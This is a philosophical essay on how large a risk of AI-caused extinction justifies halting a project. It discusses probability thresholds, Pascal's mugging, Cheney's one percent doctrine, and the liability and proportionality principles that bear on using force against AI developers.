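Taking future generations into account doesn't automatically favour stopping. Suppose that humanity's long-run survival matters most, and that without AI there is a three percent chance that humanity is destroyed by something a safe AI would have prevented, such as an engineered pandemic. Then completing an AI project makes long-run survival more likely if the project's own risk of destroying humanity is below three percent, so that is the threshold for stopping AI permanently. The more dangerous someone thinks the world would be without AI, the higher their threshold should be, starting from close to zero if they think that world would be nearly safe.

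*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the same two dangers, the risk that builds up while humanity waits and the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he stresses that any such figure is speculative. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more risk than humanity as a whole should. If so, a developer could estimate the risk honestly, reason correctly from its own interests, and still go ahead when the risk is too high for everyone else.

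## Is one percent too small or too uncertain to act on?

If 10⁵² future lives are at stake, the threshold probability for a halt can fall to 8 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Hardly anyone thinks a government should stop a company over a chance that small. Some people have the same doubt about a one percent chance of extinction. They suspect that anyone who acts on it is letting the size of the disaster make up for the lack of a good reason to expect it.

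### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Philosophers illustrate this worry with a case called Pascal's mugging. In the version in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a little money. You don't believe him, but it seems overconfident to give his story a probability of exactly zero. If you give it one chance in a trillion, the offer is worth a million happy days on average, far more than the money could buy. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise more days. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God, though the mugger promises only a finite reward.

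Paying the mugger is an example of what Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* calls fanaticism. Fanaticism is the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that having that probability of getting V is better than getting v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be has to accept this view.

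Wilkinson gives the example of a choice between two charities. Donating $2,000 to one will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives to exist in the far future. Expected-value reasoning favours the research even if the donation has only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making it succeed. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this conclusion is absurd, but concludes that avoiding it has even less plausible implications.

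### Ignoring small chances

An obvious solution is to set a cut-off, a probability below which people ignore a possibility no matter how much is at stake. Unlike a threshold probability, which depends on the intervention and its downsides, the same cut-off applies to every decision.

The French naturalist Buffon argued in a 1777 essay that people should treat any probability below about one in ten thousand as zero (translated in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). He based this threshold on a chance of death so small that sensible people disregard it. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to one that a 56-year-old man would survive the next day, and healthy men of that age do not fear dying before tomorrow. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli liked the method but pointed out that people who are already ill do fear death, and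 suggested one in a hundred thousand instead.

Buffon also considered a counterexample. A man whose friend leaves a large sum with him will write a note about it the same day, as if he might die overnight. Buffon answers that the man does this for his friend's peace of mind, since people often do more for others than for themselves. That answer is reasonable, but it weakens the case for applying Buffon's cut-off to extinction, where nearly all the people at risk are others. The cut-off is also a daily figure. If humanity ignored a one in ten thousand chance of extinction every day, it would be accepting a risk of about 3.6 percent a year.

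Kosonen mentions other cut-offs in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, including a very exact one from the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet. The lowest comes from the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes, because otherwise they will very probably ruin themselves for nothing in some situations. He thinks reasonable people may draw the line in different places.

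| Proposed by | Cut-off | One percent is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | about 1,450 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 20 trillion |

Even someone who accepts Buffon's cut-off, the highest of these, can't use it to dismiss a one percent risk on completion.

### Why cut-offs are hard to defend

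A cut-off gives different answers depending on how finely one divides the possibilities. Kosonen points out that the chance of a pandemic destroying humanity between one and two in the afternoon on 4 January 2055 may be tiny, and the chance in the next hour may be tiny too. Someone who dismissed each hour separately would ignore a large risk. Everyday precautions raise the same problem. Lewis (2023), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million chance of injury, which is below Buffon's cut-off, yet nobody concludes that looking is pointless.

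Tail discounting, a version discussed by Beckstead and Thomas in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), avoids this problem. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores the unlikely extremes at either end, except to break ties. Kosonen thinks this version probably wouldn't lead people to ignore extinction even if it were very unlikely, because some futures would be worse still and are not that improbable. But a clever trader could offer someone who follows it a series of deals that ends with them paying for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either brings back fanatical verdicts or makes preferences circular.

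Beckstead and Thomas think the trouble extends beyond the details of any one rule. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years at a probability another 0.1 percent lower, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades the prize is a number of years with 50,000 zeros, but the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

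Anyone who wants to avoid that ending must either refuse at least one of the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Timidity also has odd consequences. If there is a limit to how much good can count, for example, the importance of helping people here may depend on how well things have gone in distant galaxies. Wilkinson likewise objects that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events, even ones in ancient Egypt.

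*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, treats the paradox as a reason to set the theory aside in such cases, as people have done for most of history. Most people would probably deal with the mugger this way. But a one percent chance is far larger than the chance of winning with the devil's last ticket. It is closer to the chances that surgeons and insurers handle every day, where weighing probabilities against outcomes works well.

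Intuition is a poor guide here too. Wilkinson cites a study in which many respondents considered an operation with a one percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people treat a one percent risk as zero even when told the number, we shouldn't give much weight to the feeling that it is negligible.

### A large risk and a small effect

Lewis says one percent is "definitely not" a Pascalian probability, and he doesn't think the worry about such probabilities applies to anything above one in a million. Most people consider it prudent that airlines train pilots for engine failures, which happen about once in 400,000 flight hours and almost never cause a fatal crash. They think the same of astronomers looking for "planet killer" asteroids, although the chance of one hitting the Earth is perhaps one in a million per century, or less.

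But the chance that an intervention prevents a catastrophe can be much smaller than the risk on completion. In the earlier example of a government halting one developer, a one percent risk meant a 1 in 5,000 chance that the order would prevent a catastrophe, which is twice Buffon's cut-off. If the order were a quarter as likely to work, the chance would be 1 in 20,000, and by Buffon's rule the government should ignore it. A campaigner who raises the chance of a successful halt by a thousandth of its value in the original example has a one in five million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Of the cut-offs in the table, only Monton's is lower.

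Kosonen calls this the "No Difference Argument" and considers it the strongest of the three she discusses for neglecting the far future. She replies with the example of an asteroid that many defence systems could try to stop. Each has a tiny chance of hitting it, but if enough of them fire, one probably will. If every operator reasons that their own shot is too unlikely to matter, nobody fires and the asteroid strikes. She concludes that people should consider what they can achieve together. According to a forum summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, her deliberately cautious estimate is that spending a billion dollars on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the risk of extinction from AI this century is only 0.1 percent and that the money would remove one percent of that risk.

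A reader of the summary objected that someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to consider the collective probability, because each person controls only their own choice. The objection has some force against a lone campaigner, who can't count on others to join, but it matters less for a government, which can coordinate many people's efforts.

### Where the figure comes from

The pilot's number is far smaller than one percent, but it comes from counting engine failures over a great many flights. There is no such record for superintelligence. Forecasters normally start from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and the estimate for AI depends almost entirely on which class they choose. Treating superintelligence as one more new technology suggests a low risk, since none has wiped out humanity so far, while comparing it to the arrival of a more capable species suggests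 a high one.

Without agreed data, experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. LeCun puts the risk far below that of nuclear war, while Yampolskiy thinks catastrophe is nearly certain. Experts also don't all define "doom" the same way. As Axios notes, some people mean human extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

Waiting will do little to show whose estimate of the risk was right. Someone who puts the risk of extinction over the next ten years at one percent gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving them, and someone who puts it at one in a hundred thousand gives a 99.999 percent chance. If humanity does survive, that will favor the second estimate only slightly, and not nearly enough to discredit the first. Forecasters of extinction can't check their estimates against repeated outcomes, as weather forecasters do every day.

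People can easily choose a number for the conclusion it supports. One percent sounds modest, but a one percent chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million. That can justify a great deal, so the figure is convenient for anyone who already wants a project stopped. Others may say "one percent" when they only mean that they can't rule out a catastrophe. Developers have a motive to settle on a low number, or to exaggerate how powerful their systems will become. A government that hears many warnings and acts on the highest estimate will tend to act on an exaggerated one, and this problem gets worse when many people act independently.

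Suppose a minister is 90 percent confident that the sceptics are right and the project is harmless, but sees a ten percent chance that the researchers who put the risk at ten percent are right. Her own estimate should be 0.1 × 0.1, or one percent. To get down to Buffon's one in ten thousand, she would have to be 99.9 percent confident that those researchers are wrong, which is hard to justify if the evidence is as poor as the sceptics say. The same reasoning would give some weight to the mugger's claim, so she still has to judge whether the people raising the alarm have reasons worth taking seriously. Unlike the mugger, who offers only his word, AI researchers give arguments she can examine.

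She might also refuse to settle on a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. If she can say only that the risk is between 0.01 and 10 percent, the halt, assuming it doesn't backfire, saves between 16,000 and 16 million expected lives. If its other harms are as bad as 400,000 deaths, it does more harm than good at the low end of that range and far more good than harm at the high end. She can't decide which end to use by expected-value reasoning alone.

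Ordering the halt may not be the safe choice, because she is also uncertain about its effects. With an even chance that the developer finishes and a ten percent risk if it does, the project causes 400 million expected deaths if nobody intervenes. The order prevents 16 million of them if it doesn't backfire, but adds 4 million on balance if backfire raises the danger by five percent. Anyone who argues that the project must stop because nobody can show it is safe should also ask for proof that stopping it is safe. Unreliable estimates are therefore the strongest objection to interventions that would do great harm if the estimate were wrong. They are a much weaker objection to requiring a developer to share its safety tests, which places little burden on the developer and may improve the estimate.

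### Cheney's one percent doctrine

In November 2001, American officials learned that retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Vice President Dick Cheney responded that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that the issue was the response, not the analysis. Suskind argues that this principle went on to shape the administration's policy more widely, including on Iraq.

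The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Their main justification was that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Earlier that month, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency had told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Well over a hundred thousand Iraqi civilians died violently in the war and the years of fighting that followed.

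Iraq is an imperfect test of the doctrine because the administration did not tell the public that the chance of Iraqi weapons was one percent. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was no doubt about them, and American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had chemical and biological ones. The war resulted at least partly from overestimating that chance, and a government that required a 50 percent chance before acting might have made the same mistake.

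But the doctrine makes such mistakes harder to correct. If an official starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a weapons programme exists, the inspectors' findings would have to be more than 99 times as likely without a programme as with one to bring that chance below one percent. A few months of finding nothing is seldom such strong evidence, so under this rule, inspections have almost no chance of preventing a war.

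In his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises the doctrine for ignoring the risks of acting. A war may also have a one percent chance of ending in disaster, for instance if terrorists get hold of weapons in the chaos. If officials had to treat that chance as a certainty too, the doctrine would both require and forbid the war. In practice, people avoid the contradiction by applying the rule only to the danger they already have in mind. Sunstein wants governments to consider how likely and how bad the outcomes of acting and of not acting are, and to take special care over catastrophic ones, even unlikely ones.

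Treating a one percent chance as a certainty can change which option looks worse. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a terrorist nuclear weapon would kill 500,000 people and a war to prevent it would kill 100,000. A one percent chance of the attack amounts to 5,000 expected deaths, so the war would kill twenty times as many people as the attack would be expected to. If we treat the attack as certain, it looks five times worse than the war.

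Human extinction would be so bad that even a one percent chance of it is frightening, without any exaggeration of the probability. Someone can therefore reject Cheney's rule, which treats a one percent chance as a certainty, and still think a one percent risk from AI justifies drastic measures. But they would have to show that those measures reduce the overall risk, which Cheney's rule leaves out.

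### Can any fixed line be right?

A law or treaty might still name a figure, such as one percent, above which states may halt a project. Choosing one percent rather than 0.9 or two would be somewhat arbitrary, but speed limits and voting ages are also arbitrary within a range, and they are useful because everyone knows in advance where the line is. A published figure also leaves officials less room to invent one afterwards.

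The comparison is imperfect because nobody can measure a project's risk on completion the way police measure a car's speed. Developers would find it hard to know whether they were over the line, and most disputes would shift from where the line should be to whose estimate counts. Developers could also get around a fixed line by dividing up their work. If a project were split into twenty stages, each with a 0.5 percent risk, every stage would stay below one percent, although the whole project would carry a risk of about 9.5 percent. Lewis's answer to this slicing problem is to count a risk as large enough if it meets the threshold on at least one reasonable way of slicing it. For a legal line, that would mean applying it to the whole project as well as to each stage.

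Another objection is that a one percent threshold would justify intervention against many activities besides AI. In her interview, Kosonen cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which give engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe and unaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance. If a one percent chance of catastrophe is enough to justify force, states might also seem justified in attacking foreign laboratories that make viruses more transmissible in order to study them.

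Some people will accept part of that conclusion. The United States stopped new funding for some experiments of this kind in 2014, lifted the pause in 2017 and ordered another in 2025. People who support such pauses see no inconsistency in wanting similar restraint in AI. Others point out that Ord's figure covers every laboratory and every would-be attacker for a century, so the risk from any one research project is presumably far below one percent, while a single project to build superintelligence might account for a much larger share of the risk from AI. The experiments may also help people prepare for natural pandemics, though a safe AI would have benefits too.

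These replies support mild interventions better than they support force. Withdrawing a grant from a risky experiment seems reasonable even if the chance of catastrophe is well below one percent, but bombing the laboratory could release the virus. Many people would put the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war this century above one percent, but almost nobody concludes that states should attack nuclear-armed countries, because an attack could easily start that war.

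## Does risking everyone's life make a developer liable to force?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) describes a taxi ride with your two closest relatives. The bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. That would save five minutes, but there is a one percent chance of a crash that kills all four of you. Häggström expects you to say no, and argues that the head of an AI company has even more reason to hold back, because billions of lives are at stake, nobody knows the true probability of catastrophe, and the company head, unlike the driver, has not asked the people at risk.

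The case shows that saving five minutes doesn't justify a one percent risk of death. It doesn't show that one percent is always too much, since many people would accept that risk in an operation that might cure a serious illness. It shows most clearly the importance of asking. If you refuse and the driver accelerates anyway, most people would say he has wronged you even if the car lands safely.

You could then pull the handbrake. It is harder to say whether you could also break the driver's arm, or kill him if nothing else would stop the car. The same question arises about using force against a developer.

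### How much risk scientists have been willing to run

The best-known limit on acceptable risk comes from the first atomic test. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the novelist Pearl Buck, who in 1959 recalled a conversation with Arthur Compton, a physicist who had led a laboratory in the American atomic bomb project. According to Buck, Compton would have abandoned the project if calculations had put the chance of destroying the earth above about three in a million. A risk of that size amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, and a one percent risk is more than 3,000 times larger.

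Buck's account may not be reliable. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because igniting the atmosphere was impossible. AI Impacts thinks Compton probably did set the limit, since he lived for three years after Buck's article and never disputed it. That is weak evidence, but Bethe's claim also goes further than the physicists' own 1946 report, which found ignition very unlikely but ended, as Häggström points out, by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable".

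Physicists have discussed much stricter limits for particle colliders. In 1999, the year before a new American collider opened, one group calculated that it had at most a two in a hundred million chance of destroying the planet, and called this bound safe. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that the bound still allowed 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would permit an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. He proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion per year, or one in ten billion trillion if future generations count. Limits that low may be impossible to follow. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global disaster, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

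For AI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has set a far higher limit of two percent, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. He calls such a limit a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström won't give his own, but he warns against applying any such limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried a two percent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the end. Häggström would rather make developers prove beforehand that the risk is small. According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, also wants AI to face the same "proof of safety" demands as other high-stakes technologies.

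These limits differ so much partly because the people who set them expected different benefits. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) uses the risks someone accepts to show how they weigh benefits against lives. A demolition worker who blows up a building for profit, knowing there is a one percent chance that someone is inside, acts as if sparing an innocent life were worth at most 100 times the profit. At an 80 percent chance, that falls to 1.25 times the profit. By the same arithmetic, a developer who accepts a ten percent risk of catastrophe acts as if preventing it were worth at most ten times the project's benefits. Accepting that risk only to beat competitors to market would show contempt for everyone else. A company that sincerely expects to give people centuries of extra life might not be showing contempt, but it would still be ignoring whether those people agreed.

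### When does a risk wrong the people who bear it?

Small risks are a problem for anyone who thinks in terms of rights. If everyone has a right not to be killed, we must either accept that imposing even a one in a million chance of death violates it, in which case nobody may drive, or specify how large the chance must be.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considers allowing any risky act as long as whoever does it compensates the people it hurts. He objects that people would fear harms they might never suffer, and nobody would compensate them for that fear. He therefore lets a community prohibit dangerous activities, but requires it to compensate people the ban disadvantages. If it forbids a man with epilepsy to drive, for example, it must compensate him for having to get around in other ways.

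Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. So on Nozick's view the state may presumably ban the project, and it probably owes the developer little for doing so. The ban is more like forbidding someone to play Russian roulette with strangers than forbidding them to drive, which would set them back compared with everybody else because driving is an ordinary part of life.

Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out, in work collected in *Rights, Restitution, and Risk* (1986), that someone who lights a gas stove puts the neighbours at a tiny risk of an explosion. Few would say that this wrongs them. She later came to doubt that people have any right against risk as such, beyond their right against the harm itself. Her later view explains why nobody needs the neighbours' permission to light a stove, but it has trouble explaining how the taxi driver who lands safely wronged anyone, because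 that driver violated no right against harm. A project with a one percent risk of catastrophe resembles that taxi ride, because 99 times out of 100 the catastrophe never comes.

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson holds that people may not expose others to danger unless the exposure is part of a fair exchange of risks and benefits that works to everyone's advantage. Driving is such an exchange, because drivers endanger each other and each gains from the freedom to drive. AI development fits this standard badly, because a few companies endanger eight billion people who can't endanger the companies in return and have no assured share of the gains. A developer could improve its case by sharing the benefits widely and giving the public a say.

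But it is unclear what giving the public a say would require. Häggström cites Hansson's point that informed consent, as used in medicine, lets each person opt out. For a technology that affects the whole world, that would give everyone a veto and stop nearly all large projects. Any weaker requirement would expose some people to the risk against their will. Häggström instead wants majority agreement, which would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in 2025 that nothing like this existed.

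Nozick and Hansson can both explain why a community might forbid a project with a one percent risk of catastrophe. The amount of force the community may use against people who defy the ban depends on what those people have done to lose their protection against force.

### Liability to defensive harm

Someone who is liable to defensive harm has lost, through his own conduct, the right not to be harmed when harming him would avert a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) contrasts this with cases where harming a person who keeps that right is justified because the alternative is much worse. The usual example is diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one. That one person may demand compensation, and some philosophers think he may also fight back, whereas a would-be murderer whose victim stops him by force may do neither.

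Liability comes in degrees. A person may be liable to be arrested, or to have their equipment seized, without being liable to be killed. Philosophers mostly discuss killing because it is the hardest case, but for an AI project the more practical question is whether a state may close a laboratory by force and detain the people who resist.

*The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan 2005) argues that people become liable to defensive force when they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and their action has no objective justification. Its central example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control by bad luck and is about to kill a pedestrian. The driver is not to blame, but he chose to operate a dangerous machine knowing there was a small risk, and the pedestrian didn't. Since one of them must die, McMahan thinks it is fairer that the driver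 does. He thinks a man is not liable if his mobile phone will detonate a bomb because a villain has secretly tampered with it, since the man had no reason to suspect that making a call could hurt anyone.

The encyclopedia describes several rival accounts of what makes a person liable to force. Thomson's causal account requires only that she will violate somebody's right unless she is stopped, even if she has no control over it, as when the wind blows her down a well onto someone at the bottom. Kimberly Ferzan's culpability account requires that she be blameworthy. Jonathan Quong's moral status account requires that she treat others as if they lacked rights they actually have. We can see where these accounts disagree by comparing two chief executives who might be running a project that would in fact cause a catastrophe.

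| Account | She believes the risk is ten percent and goes ahead | She has good evidence that the project is safe, but is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | liable | liable |
| Culpability | liable, if going ahead is blameworthy | not liable |
| Responsibility | liable | liable to less harm, if she could foresee some risk |
| Moral status | unclear | probably not liable, if careful AI work is a justified practice like careful driving |

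The moral status account is unclear about the first executive because she may fully accept that people have a right to life but believe that the benefits of AI are great enough to override it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, David Clark objects that the account exempts anyone who mistakenly believes that a right is overridden. If he is right, it exempts the kind of executive that critics of AI companies have in mind.

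### Executives, engineers, investors and bystanders

On McMahan's account, liability requires foresight and the right kind of causal connection to the threat. A chief executive who knows the risk and directs the project meets both conditions. An engineer who trains the models does too, though she contributes less. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, one person makes arrows, another dips them in poison and a third shoots them at a victim, and it seems wrong to call only the archer liable. But if responsibility is unequal and the harm can't be shared, McMahan would put all the harm on the most responsible person, who here seems to be the executive.

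An engineer who works only on safety may not be liable at all if her work makes the catastrophe less likely. Her case is less clear if her work mainly reassures regulators who would otherwise have stopped the project.

McMahan's examples of remote causes help in judging whether investors are liable. He thinks an official whose dishonest legal arguments make torture possible is liable, even though somebody else carries it out. He thinks a murderer's mother is not, although she could have foreseen a tiny chance that her child would kill someone. He doesn't work out what distinguishes the two cases. A venture capitalist who reads the warnings and then pays for the project to be finished looks more like the official. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns a few shares is more like a civilian whose country is fighting an unjust war. Several philosophers think such civilians individually contribute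 too little to be liable to be killed. Even the venture capitalist's liability may matter little in practice, because harming her after the developer has spent the money wouldn't stop the project.

A cleaner at the data centre, or a family living next to it, has done nothing to lose any rights. Force that would be justified against an executive alone may be wrong if it would also hurt the cleaner or the family.

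### What if the project would have been harmless?

McMahan's careful driver becomes liable when his car goes out of control. A minute earlier he imposed a small risk on pedestrians, but none of them could justifiably have harmed him for it. A project with a one percent risk of catastrophe is like a car with a one percent chance of going out of control later. If the project would have turned out safe, its executive never threatened anyone with a catastrophe, so by McMahan's main criterion she was never liable. An outsider who uses force to stop such a project therefore has a 99 percent chance of using it against people who are not liable.

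One reply is that recklessness can be enough. If a man points a gun at a stranger for fun, knowing it has a one percent chance of firing, most people would let the stranger defend herself, even if the gun would not have gone off. McMahan discusses a villain who pulls the trigger without knowing that his gun is unloaded, and doubts that the intended victim would wrong the villain by killing him. But McMahan admits that he doesn't know where to draw the line once liability no longer requires an actual threat. An executive who hopes that everybody will live is also very different from either gunman.

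Lazar's work on risk also counts against the outsider. He argues that killing an innocent person is a worse wrong if the killer thought the victim was more likely to be innocent. Someone who kills a harmless engineer believing there was a one percent chance she was a threat does something worse than someone who was 90 percent sure she was.

Lazar's *In dubious battle* compares two ways to decide under this kind of doubt. One is to require a fixed level of confidence, like proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial. If that standard applied to whether the target is liable, it would rule out killing a developer's staff over a one or ten percent risk of catastrophe, however many lives were at stake, unless recklessness alone made them liable. The other is to weigh possible wrongs by their probability, as decision theory does. Lazar rejects the fixed standard, and endorsed the second approach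 in a talk also called *In Dubious Battle*. On that approach, high enough stakes can in principle make up for doubt about liability, so how we count the stakes matters a great deal.

### Eighty million deaths or one percent each?

A one percent risk of killing everyone has an expected toll of about 80 million deaths. For each person, it is a one percent chance of dying, roughly what someone in their early sixties faces in an ordinary year. Proportionality requires that the harm done by force is not too great for the harm it averts, and these two ways of describing the harm averted suggest very different limits on force.

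Vallentyne, in *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing*, defends one of the more permissive views. He thinks there can be a right to use lethal defence even against an attack that is far off and unlikely, if the harm multiplied by its probability is great enough. The principle he spells out counts only harm to the person defending herself, so the relevant figure is one percent of one death rather than 80 million, although he hopes to extend the principle to the defence of others. He also means objective probabilities, not estimates such as a researcher's best guess of ten percent, and objective probabilities would all be zero or one if the future is already fixed.

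We should not judge a threat to many people only by the risk to each of them, although considering people separately has some support elsewhere in the ethics of defence. Frances Kamm holds that when several attackers threaten a victim, we should compare the threatened wrong with what the victim must do to each attacker separately. If we also considered the people at risk separately, nobody could complain of more than a one percent chance of death, and killing an executive to remove that risk might seem excessive. But suppose a poisoner's plan will kill one person in every hundred, chosen at random. Each person's risk is again one percent, yet it would be absurd to limit the force against him to what one person's risk would justify, because he will kill 80 million people.

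The developer and the poisoner impose the same risk on each person and the same eighty million expected deaths, so that number is a fair measure of what is at stake in both cases. But only the poisoner is sure to be liable, because the poisoner will certainly kill people and the developer probably won't.

Patrick Tomlin argues that simply comparing expected harm with expected good is a mistake. The totals can hide who suffers the harm. Suppose states storm a hundred laboratories whose projects each have a one percent risk of catastrophe, and one staff member dies in each raid. About 99 of the dead worked on projects that would have been harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes narrow proportionality, which limits harm to people who are liable, from wide proportionality, which limits harm to everyone else and requires a far greater benefit. Unless recklessness alone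 makes people liable, those 99 deaths have to meet the stricter standard of wide proportionality.

If the raids really would save eight billion people, they would probably pass even that test. So it is hard to reject force against a dangerous enough project on proportionality alone, unless one thinks, as Vallentyne does, that harming innocent bystanders is almost never permissible. For that reason he doubts that targeted killing by states is permissible in practice, though he doesn't object to it in principle.

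Some of the people at risk might not want protection, perhaps because they are old or ill and hope that AI will cure them. In a case from the encyclopedia, a man is beating his five adult children, four of whom refuse help while one asks for it. Most people would still let a neighbour step in. Jonathan Parry proposes leaving out the benefit to those who refuse and asking whether protecting the rest justifies the harm. If seven billion people accepted a one percent risk, the remaining billion would still face ten million expected deaths. A majority vote might make a project more legitimate, but it wouldn't waive the minority's rights.

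### Two defences a developer might offer

A developer may say that if it stopped, a rival would build the same thing. Häggström thinks this explains the companies' behaviour but doesn't excuse it. In a case that supports him, a villain holds a victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water, though 100 litres are enough to drown her. No single helper determines whether she drowns, yet it seems permissible for her to kill one of them if that is her only way to escape.

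The condition about escape matters because stopping one helper would achieve nothing if 109 litres were still left in the bath. Force against a developer who is certain to be replaced is equally pointless. Philosophers disagree over whether people can be liable to pointless harm, but even those who think they can be generally think it would be wrong to inflict it.

The rival defence is stronger if the developer is more careful than the rival and lowers the overall risk by carrying on. Its project may then be justified, and McMahan holds that a justified act doesn't make anyone liable. But he also considers a pilot in a just war whose justified raid on a military target will kill innocent people nearby. He thinks those people may defend themselves, though outsiders must stay neutral. When a project endangers everyone there are no outsiders, so it might seem that anyone could resist even a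 justified developer. But if stopping the project would raise the overall risk, resistance is hardly self-defence, because it makes the people who resist more likely to die.

The other defence is that the project could do enormous good. McMahan considers a driver who loses control of her ambulance on the way to an accident. He sees the appeal of exempting her from the liability an ordinary driver would bear, but points out that reaching the accident wouldn't justify knowingly killing a pedestrian. He also finds no clear line between her and someone taking a sick dog to the vet. A developer that hopes to cure diseases is in the ambulance driver's position if its project is going to kill everyone, because the project will never produce the cures meant to justify it. If the project is going to succeed, the developer isn't threatening a catastrophe and has less need of a defence.

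The promise of cures matters more before anyone knows how the project will turn out. It can make the developer's choice reasonable and so make the developer less blameworthy, which on McMahan's account also makes it liable to less harm. Quong disagrees that less blame means liability to less harm. He finds it implausible that a victim may use more force against a sober attacker than against one whose friends secretly gave him alcohol, if both threaten the same assault. Even on Quong's view, an outsider should count the cures among what people would lose if the project stopped.

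### Why high stakes don't make force necessary

A person can be liable to harm that nobody should inflict. Quong warns against confusing liability with permissibility all things considered. One of the main reasons it can be wrong to harm someone who is liable is that the harm is unnecessary. If shouting would make the taxi driver brake, you may not break his arm, even if we imagine eight billion people in the back seat. Stopping the car would matter far more, but shouting would stop it just as well.

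High stakes do matter if the milder method is less reliable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an attacker has a 90 percent chance of saving the victim's life and breaking the attacker's arm has a 10 percent chance, so killing seems necessary. It is less clear that killing is necessary if breaking his arm has a 70 percent chance. Suppose force had a 90 percent chance of stopping an AI project for good and a court order had a 70 percent chance. If completing the project carried a one percent risk of killing everyone, force would save 16 million more lives in expectation, before counting the risk of backfire and the other harms of force. But somebody has to show that force is more likely to work, and the number of lives at stake is no evidence of that. If the court order is more reliable, higher stakes strengthen the case for using it instead.

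Necessity doesn't always favour the option with the least total harm. McMahan thinks a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than inflict a lesser harm on a bystander. By this reasoning, closing a laboratory at great cost to its owners may be better than imposing sanctions that do somewhat less harm overall but fall on people uninvolved in the project.

Vallentyne also points out that necessity doesn't require a defender to try every milder method first, as long as none of them would have worked as well. A government with good reason to think a lawsuit would fail doesn't have to lose it before doing something else. How many milder methods remain depends partly on how close the project is to completion.

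The comparison may also have to include entirely different ways of saving lives. Suppose two runaway trolleys are each about to kill five people, and you have time to divert only one. Diverting the first would kill a workman on the side track, while diverting the second would kill nobody. It seems wrong to divert the first, even though nothing else would save those five people. Using force against an AI laboratory would be similarly hard to justify if a government with limited means could instead reduce the overall risk just as much by preparing for pandemics.

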